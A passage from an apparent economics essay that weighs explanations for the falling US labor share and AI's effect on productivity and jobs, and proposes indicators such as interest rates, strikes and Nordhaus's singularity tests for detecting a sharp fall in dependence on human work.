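Barr named technology, market concentration and weaker bargaining power as the main explanations for the long decline. Other economists add globalization, taxes and measurement. These explanations overlap, and nobody has a reliable way to divide the 11 points among them, but their timing helps show which ones matter in which periods.

Automation before modern AI fits the timing of the early decline in the labor share well, since firms were computerizing rapidly around 2000. But with an elasticity of substitution below one, cheaper computers alone would have raised the labor share. Therefore, if older automation caused the fall, it probably did so by moving tasks from people to machines.

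Globalization let companies buy goods from countries with lower wages instead of employing people at home. It may explain part of the decline in the 2000s, but it is a poor explanation for the faster fall after the pandemic because, according to Reuters, globalization has been slowing.

Market power fits the recent data better. According to the Hindustan Times article, before-tax domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. With domestic income of about $33 trillion, that increase is worth about $1.4 trillion a year.

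High profits don't prove that companies have more market power. In a note that Phillips quotes, the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli finds that the return on capital in the nonfinancial corporate sector moved to a higher level after the pandemic. If companies had just bought more of the same equipment, the return on each dollar invested should have fallen. The return should rise if companies can charge higher prices, but also if they find new tasks for machines to do.

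Profits have also shifted toward information-technology companies, which employ few people for their size. These companies now earn about 30% of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from less than 20% before the pandemic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth of the employees.

The labor share can fall even if no company replaces any workers. Suppose technology companies pay workers 30% of the value they produce and all other companies pay 55%. If technology companies grow from 10% of the economy to 16%, the overall labor share drops from 52.5% to 51%. AI could cause a shift like this just by making chip and cloud companies more profitable.

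Weaker bargaining power is a plausible long-run explanation for the decline in labor's share of income, because union membership has fallen for decades. Workers briefly gained bargaining power during the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, but have since lost it. Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute considers weaker bargaining power the main cause of the decline. Since the end of 2000, output per hour has risen 66% and inflation-adjusted hourly pay only 25%, but this gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the two figures use different price indexes. The fall in the labor share from roughly 64% to 53% accounts for about two thirds of the gap, and the different indexes account for most of the rest.

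An influx of new workers can't explain the recent decline in the labor share. Immigration could lower the share by making workers more plentiful relative to machines, but total hours worked have grown by only 0.4% a year since late 2019, while output has grown by 2.5%. If anything, slower immigration would make labor scarcer. It could also help explain why hours are barely growing, which otherwise looks like evidence of automation.

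Measurement explains part of the decline. More American businesses now pass their profits directly to their owners, who pay the tax on them. Official data count this income as profit even when it is really pay for work, as it is for many partners in law firms. Barr accepts that changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital explain some of the fall, but says the downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

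### Whether recent productivity gains come from AI

U.S. productivity growth picked up at the beginning of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, according to Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. From then until the third quarter of 2025, output per hour grew by 2.7% a year. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that businesses have been producing more with almost the same hours for two years, which it suggests may reflect a structural shift.

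But measuring from 2023 makes productivity growth look stronger, because it follows a slump that Indeed Hiring Lab attributes to a surge in hiring around 2022. The Productivity Institute (2026) gives average growth of 2.0% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2025. If growth averaged 2.7% a year after 2022, it must have averaged about 1.4% in the three years before. Some of the acceleration was therefore a recovery that could have happened without AI.

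By the latest estimate, productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.1% since 1947. The increase of 0.7 percentage points over the previous cycle equals Aghion and Bunel's forecast of what AI would add, but it can't be used to test their forecast because almost half of the current cycle came before ChatGPT.

Daco argues that the gains behind today's record profits largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, to investment, and to companies hiring less after overhiring in the wake of the pandemic. This explanation is reasonable for the period up to 2024 but less convincing for 2026, when AI agents were much more capable. Still, the national data don't yet show an acceleration that would require a new explanation.

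Investment in AI can also raise output before AI makes anyone more productive. ColoradoBiz reports that economists credited it with part of the strong growth in late 2025. Buying imported servers adds nothing to GDP directly, because the purchase is added as investment and subtracted as an import, but building a data center to house them does. Roytburg cites data showing that net US imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, had reached $450 billion a year by mid-2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023.

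Earlier technologies took years to affect productivity, so none of this is good evidence that AI will have little effect later. Daco notes that in the 1990s a few leading companies benefited from computers first, before cheaper software raised productivity, and then wages, more widely.

### Jobs, young workers and firms' use of AI

The US labor market as a whole looks steady. The Tribune reports that employers had 7.5 million job openings in September 2026, 333,000 more than in August. In September they also hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, while 3.4 million workers quit. Mass replacement by AI should increase layoffs, but they did not rise. AI could still be having a smaller effect through slower hiring, particularly on people looking for their first job.

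The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment by workers' age and by how strongly AI could affect their jobs. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed jobs, after adjusting for changes that affected everyone at the same firm. Employment of older workers in the exposed jobs did not fall similarly.

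The August 2026 update puts the employment gap for young workers at 19% but finds no widespread displacement. The gap is relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for instance, a 19% gap would mean that employment in exposed jobs had fallen by 11%.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Most of the jobs AI can do are computer work that people can often do from home, and firms may prefer not to hire beginners they can't train in person. The 2025 study found a similar pattern in jobs that people can't do remotely, which counts against this explanation. Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that firms hired too many people in the boom of 2021 and 2022 and have cut back since. Controlling for changes at each firm accounts for a general hiring freeze, but not for a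 decision to stop recruiting junior programmers in particular.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on labor's share of national income would be small. If young workers in the most exposed jobs received 1% of all pay, a 19% cut in their total pay would lower that share by only 0.1 percentage points. The finding matters more because it is an early sign of where AI can replace people, and because young workers who miss out on these jobs also miss the experience that senior jobs require.

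AI might also reduce pay without reducing employment. In the Hindustan Times article, Karabarbounis suggests that AI may already be lowering the labor share because it can do some tasks that highly paid workers used to do. A computer science graduate might then still find a job, but at lower pay. Studies that only count jobs would not show the drop in pay.

Firms still use AI too little for it to have very large effects on the whole economy. The Census Bureau counted 22% of US firms as AI users by August 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, though a firm counts even if only one employee drafts emails with a chatbot. Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed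 at 37%. In November, Barr also described AI use as "still limited so far", according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* (2026).

### How far the four measures have moved

Of the four measures of human input, only the labor share has clearly fallen.

| Measure | Change | How much AI could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks people do | No official count | Unknown |
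| Hours worked | Up 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | No fall to explain |
| Labor share | Down about 11 points since 2000, including 1.8 in the year to mid-2026 | Probably well under 2 points |
| Output lost if people stopped working | Not observable, but at least about half | No sign of a fall |

The upper limit of 2 points for AI's effect on the labor share comes from attributing to AI the entire drop since the start of 2024, nearly all of which happened after mid-2025. This is a high estimate because rising prices account for much of the drop, and some of the rest reflects the profits of companies selling AI equipment. The true effect could exceed 2 points only if something else had been pushing the labor share up at the same time.

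Hours worked are weaker evidence than they look. If AI let firms avoid hiring people they would otherwise have needed, hours would have grown faster without it, and aggregate data can't show how many hires firms avoided. The task measure is no better, because the share of firms using AI doesn't show how many tasks those firms have handed over to it.

The labor share is still a lower bound on the share of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working, so US businesses would lose at least 53% of their output. If employers use market power to pay people less than they add to output, the loss would be larger than the labor share.

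## What evidence would show a sharp fall in human input

A labor share of 53% means US businesses still depend heavily on people. The four main positions on AGI differ on how that will change, and they imply different patterns in the economic data.

### What the four positions predict

The table shows what each position predicts as AI takes over more work. Prices of human services are relative to the prices of machine-made goods.

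| | Labor's share goes to zero | Big changes before full automation | Weak links | Demand for people | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Falls toward zero | Falls while people still have tasks | Stable, or rises | May fall, but stays substantial | Partly |
| Wages relative to GDP | Fall toward zero | Fall, even if pay rises at first | Keep up | Keep up where customers want people | Partly |
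| Hours worked | May hardly change | May hardly change | Steady | Steady, with more in care and the arts | No |
| Output growth | Matches growth of compute | Could pass 20% a year | Speeds up slowly | No particular rate | Yes |
| Income paid to compute | Nearly all income | Rises quickly | Stable or falling share | Limited by spending on people | Yes |
| Prices of human services | Capped by the cost of compute | Rise, then fall | Keep rising | Keep rising, even where machines are cheaper | Yes |

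Hours worked are the least useful measure, because all four positions are consistent with people continuing to work. Wages relative to GDP provide little information beyond the labor share, since the two measures diverge only if hours change.

Output growth is more informative. Growth above 20% a year while people still did a third of all tasks would be strong evidence against the weak-link view. Growth that stayed near 2.5% for a decade after AI had taken over most computer work would be evidence against the view that big changes come early.

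Prices can distinguish the weak-link view from the view that demand protects human work, but only in jobs a machine can already do for less. In those jobs, pay should fall if people earned well only because machines couldn't do their tasks, but hold up if customers want a person.

None of these measures can show early on whether the weak-link view or Restrepo's is right. In the two-task economy described earlier, the wage climbed to 10 and then dropped to 1 on the day AI learned to do repairs. Until that day, the data would have supported the weak-link view.

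Slow growth is also ambiguous, since something other than labor could be holding the economy back. Trammell and Korinek note that when inputs are strong complements, output eventually grows only as fast as the slowest-growing input, and nearly all income goes to whoever supplies that input. If growth stayed slow while income shifted from workers to the owners of land and power stations, labor would probably no longer be the scarce input.

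### Why the labor share alone misleads

For about two centuries, the economic growth rate and labor's share of income in industrialized countries each stayed roughly constant over long periods. The economist Nicholas Kaldor identified these patterns in 1957. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it ends either or both of them.

The labor share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as expensive oil or the growth of companies that employ few people. It can also stay level while machines take over most tasks, if those tasks become cheap fast enough.

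The speed of a fall is more informative than its size. Suppose output grows by 10% a year and total labor income by 2%. After five years, the labor share is

53% × (1.02 ÷ 1.10)⁵ ≈ 36%.

The table compares this with a loss of one percentage point a year.

| Years from now | Output +10%, labor income +2% | One point lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 49% | 52% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 48% |

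In the fast case, the labor share drops by almost four points in the first year, far more than the few tenths of a point by which statisticians usually revise it. A drop of one point a year is much harder to interpret, because ordinary changes in prices and profits can produce it.

Workers' total income can grow more in the fast case than in a slower one. In the fast case, it is 10% higher after five years, while output is 61% higher and all other income has more than doubled. If the labor share instead falls one percentage point a year while output grows at an ordinary 2%, workers' total income is the same after five years as at the start. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) also finds in simulations that wages and the labor share are not directly linked. The labor share depends strongly on capital per worker, while wages respond more to the stock of knowledge.

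Even a fall to 36% wouldn't show that production could continue without people, since the remaining human tasks might still be essential.

### More direct tests of dependence on people

A firm or industry that grows for years while using fewer hours of human work is better evidence, provided the count includes its suppliers' hours. Suppose an insurer doubles its output and cuts its own staff's hours from 1,000 to 600 a week, but the hours worked by its outside call centers and software contractors rise from 500 to 1,200. The insurer's own hours per unit of output fall by 70%. With the suppliers included, hours per unit fall by only 40%, and total weekly hours rise from 1,500 to 1,800.

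Researchers can estimate the hours worked across a supply chain from input–output tables, which record what industries buy from each other. They would also have to count workers abroad, or moving a call center overseas would look like automation.

The growth has to last for years because firms sometimes keep more staff than they need after a downturn. If they have 5% too many hours, productivity normally rises by 1.5% a year, and output grows by 2.5% a year, they can go about five years without adding hours, even with no new technology.

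Fortune reports that US employers added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, after revisions, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson interpreted this as a sign of AI's effect on productivity. But *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a labor market recovering from a disruption can produce the same pattern. Through 2025, labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. Growth in capital input also slowed, which one would not expect if firms were replacing people with machines on a large scale.

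Strikes and absences come closest to testing what would happen if people stopped working. A useful measure is the percentage of output lost divided by the percentage of hours lost. In the earlier example, when half of all labor stops, this ratio is about 1 with half the tasks automated, 0.6 with 80% automated and 0.2 with 90% automated. If the ratio fell steadily across many strikes, it would mean that firms depended less on the workers who walked out.

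Individual strikes, however, are unreliable evidence of how much firms need workers. Firms can sell existing stock, ask managers to fill in, and make up lost output later, which makes the loss from a strike look too small. The loss can also look too large, because a firm that can't replace its staff in a week might manage it in a year. Unions may also prefer to strike where stopping work does the most damage, so we would learn little from strikes about workplaces that hardly need people.

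Comparing output on public holidays with output on normal days would provide many more cases, but a power station that runs through a holiday with a small crew can still fail within months without maintenance.

Another test is to estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor directly. If the price of AI halves relative to wages, the change in spending reveals the elasticity:

| Elasticity | AI used per hour of labor | Spending on AI relative to pay |
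|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | No change |
| 2 | +300% | +100% |

If AI keeps getting cheaper and firms' spending on it still rises relative to their spending on pay, AI is probably replacing labor overall. That would usually lower labor's share of income, though not necessarily wages.

The estimate depends on the period it covers. Jones and Tonetti point out that the elasticity between capital and labor no longer equals the elasticity between tasks once firms can move tasks from people to machines. A study covering a few months would mostly miss the moves that a study covering several years would include. Better AI also makes the test harder, because the price of a finished task can fall by a different amount than the price of a token.

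Researchers could also check whether output follows compute more closely than it follows employment. In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as compute in the long run. The economy is far from that point, since computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year while US output grew by a few percent.

In a competitive economy, a 10% increase in compute raises output by about 0.1% if compute earns 1% of all income, and by about 9% if it earns 90%. Comparing firms or regions could reveal a rise in this effect even if market power distorted the income data. The comparison should leave out companies that make or rent out chips, because their sales rise with compute whether or not anyone else becomes less dependent on workers. Successful firms also buy more compute and hire more people, so the best evidence would come from outside shocks, such as a sudden chip shortage.

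### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines a singularity as the time when economic growth exceeds 20% a year.

One argument starts from the falling cost of computing, which dropped by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. If the elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs is above one, computers' share of income rises as they get cheaper. Because computers also help produce more computers, growth then accelerates.

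In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital becoming 10% more productive each year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all income, yet by year 80 wages are growing by 200% a year. Pay can rise this quickly while labor's share of income shrinks toward zero because people and machines remain imperfect substitutes in this model. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the cost of compute caps wages.

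Nordhaus applies six tests to US data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Ambiguous | Estimates close to one |
| Accelerating productivity | Negative | Growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising capital share | Positive | Would reach 80% around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
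| Rising share of information capital | Positive | More than 100 years from dominance |
| Hidden productivity gains | Negative | No broad surge outside information technology |

He also tested whether consumers were shifting spending toward goods with rapidly falling prices, which would raise growth. Consumers were shifting slightly away from those goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

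Nordhaus published the final version in 2021. The capital share has kept rising, but labor productivity growth since late 2019 is still close to its average since 1947.

The 2100 date depends on extrapolating capital's share of income in a straight line. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%, and he projects that the share will rise 0.47 percentage points a year. Income other than labor compensation now makes up about 47% of US nonfarm business output, 33 points below that level.

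| Rise in the capital share | Years until it reaches 80% |
|---|---|
| 0.47 points a year, Nordhaus's estimate | 70 |
| 1 point a year | 33 |
| 1.8 points a year, as in the year to mid-2026 | 18 |
| Output +10% a year, labor income +2% | 13 |

None of these is a forecast, and the third row extrapolates from a year in which rising prices accounted for much of the change. A straight-line projection is also a poor way to estimate the timing of a process that is supposed to accelerate.

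The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor matters even more. To raise the capital share from 47% to 80%, effective capital per worker would have to grow about 1,900-fold with an elasticity of 1.25, but only 20-fold with an elasticity of 2. Nordhaus's evidence on this test is ambiguous. He finds an elasticity above one for information capital as a whole, but possibly below one for its equipment component since 2000.

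Commenters in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* raise similar doubts. One says that the data are limited and short-term, and that the model relies on strong opinions about how technology changes. Another accepts the tests as some evidence against a singularity soon, but adds that even a singularity a century away would be among the most important facts about the future.

An economy could also fail the elasticity test and still reach runaway growth. *Data-Driven Automation* describes a model in which output becomes unbounded in finite time without Nordhaus's assumption that capital and labor are easy substitutes. In the model, the data that improve machines don't wear out, and investment adds more capital. A low elasticity is therefore evidence against runaway growth only if the number of tasks machines can do isn't growing quickly.

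The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* builds on Nordhaus's six indicators. It scores each one by fixed rules over time, so that no single indicator determines the result. The lab cautions that a positive reading would be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but wouldn't prove that it was coming.

### Interest rates as an early signal

Nordhaus's indicators mostly measure changes that have already happened. Interest rates could respond earlier, because investors who buy a 30-year bond have to think about the next 30 years.

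In a 2023 forum post that later became an academic paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and no reason if they expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates in either case.

A standard approximation is

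real interest rate ≈ impatience + 2 × expected growth + yearly risk of catastrophe − caution.

Under a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, the real interest rate rises by 2 percentage points for each percentage point of expected growth. If expected growth rose from 2% to 10% a year, the real interest rate would rise by 16 percentage points. People also save more when their future income is uncertain, which pushes the rate down.

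Interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

However, low interest rates can't rule out a modest chance of transformative AI. Suppose money has a probability p of being useless in 30 years, either because everything is free or because nobody is alive. A bond that pays out then is worth only 1 − p times as much today, which raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30.

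| Chance that money is useless in 30 years | Increase in 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 5.4 points |

Even a 10% chance of this extreme outcome would add only about a third of a point to interest rates, which changes in government borrowing could easily hide. Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but weak evidence that they consider it impossible.

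Interest rates seem to fall rather than rise when AI improves. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

The declines were concentrated around releases that moved a forecast of general AI on the prediction site Metaculus to an earlier date. The pattern doesn't depend on any one, two or three releases, and it persists when Andrews and Farboodi control for other economic news. The effects probably don't simply add up, though, because thirty permanent drops of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered long-term Treasury yields by 3 points, and yields didn't fall nearly that much.

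By the formula above, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for better AI to make investors more pessimistic about growth, so economists have proposed other explanations:

- The gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save much of their income, which increases demand for safe bonds.
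- The investors who determine bond prices may not be the people who gain from AI, and may expect to consume less even if the economy grows faster.
- AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, develop this explanation.

Any of these would allow yields to fall while growth expectations rise. In Andrews and Farboodi's summary, a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That difference is hard to explain with a theory based only on how capable AI becomes.

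Interest rates could also rise without any expectation of faster growth. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world where the households that are richest when transformative AI arrives get control of more of its labor. In the model, households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially. High rates would then partly reflect competition for control of AI labor.

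Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth provides. If AI just makes today's goods plentiful, people have less reason to save. But if they expect it to produce a drug that adds ten healthy years to their lives, they may save more so they can afford it.

The basic theory still has some support. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the academic version of Chow and colleagues' work finds that countries with higher real rates on medium-term bonds tend to have higher expected and actual growth. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weaker or even negative relationship.

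If long-term real interest rates rose by several percentage points and inflation and government debt couldn't explain the rise, that would be a serious warning of a sharp fall in human input. Small changes mean little, and rates that stay low are only slightly reassuring.

Corporate investment suggests more optimistic expectations for AI. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies would be risking bankruptcy if they didn't expect profits to grow in proportion to their spending. In their model, the planned spending makes sense if a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

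Executives can be wrong, and they might invest this much just to avoid losing customers to a rival. Large profits also don't require AI to replace workers.

### Which signs would appear first

The signs below run roughly from earliest to latest. Some depend only on what investors expect, while others would appear only after AI had taken over much of the work.

| Sign | Possible false alarm | Possible missed alarm |
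|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI far beyond current revenue | A bubble, or a fight for market share | Better algorithms need few new chips |
| Much higher long-term real interest rates | Government debt or inflation risk | Investors don't believe it, or buy bonds for safety |
| Pay falls for skills AI has just learned | Too many graduates, or a hiring slump | Employers cut hiring before pay |
| Spending on AI rises relative to pay as AI gets cheaper | Firms are experimenting | AI can replace people but still costs slightly too much |
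| Industries grow for years with fewer hours, including suppliers' | Recovery from overhiring | Laws or customs keep people on the payroll |
| Labor share falls several points a year | High oil prices, or profits from market power | Automated work becomes cheap as fast as it spreads |
| Output growth follows compute | A boom in building data centers | Energy shortages slow growth |
| Strikes and absences barely reduce output | Stocks and overtime hide the loss | Workers strike only where firms still need them |

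The signs may not appear in this order. If compute is the constraint, AI spreads gradually, and the middle signs should appear years before the last ones. If the constraint is algorithms, pay could keep rising until AI learns the last essential tasks, and several signs could then appear within months of each other.

The length of that warning also depends on which tasks are automated last. If they are physical, companies will need time to build robots, and the orders for them will be visible before the robots start work. If they can be done on a computer, a software update could be enough, provided enough chips already exist to run it.
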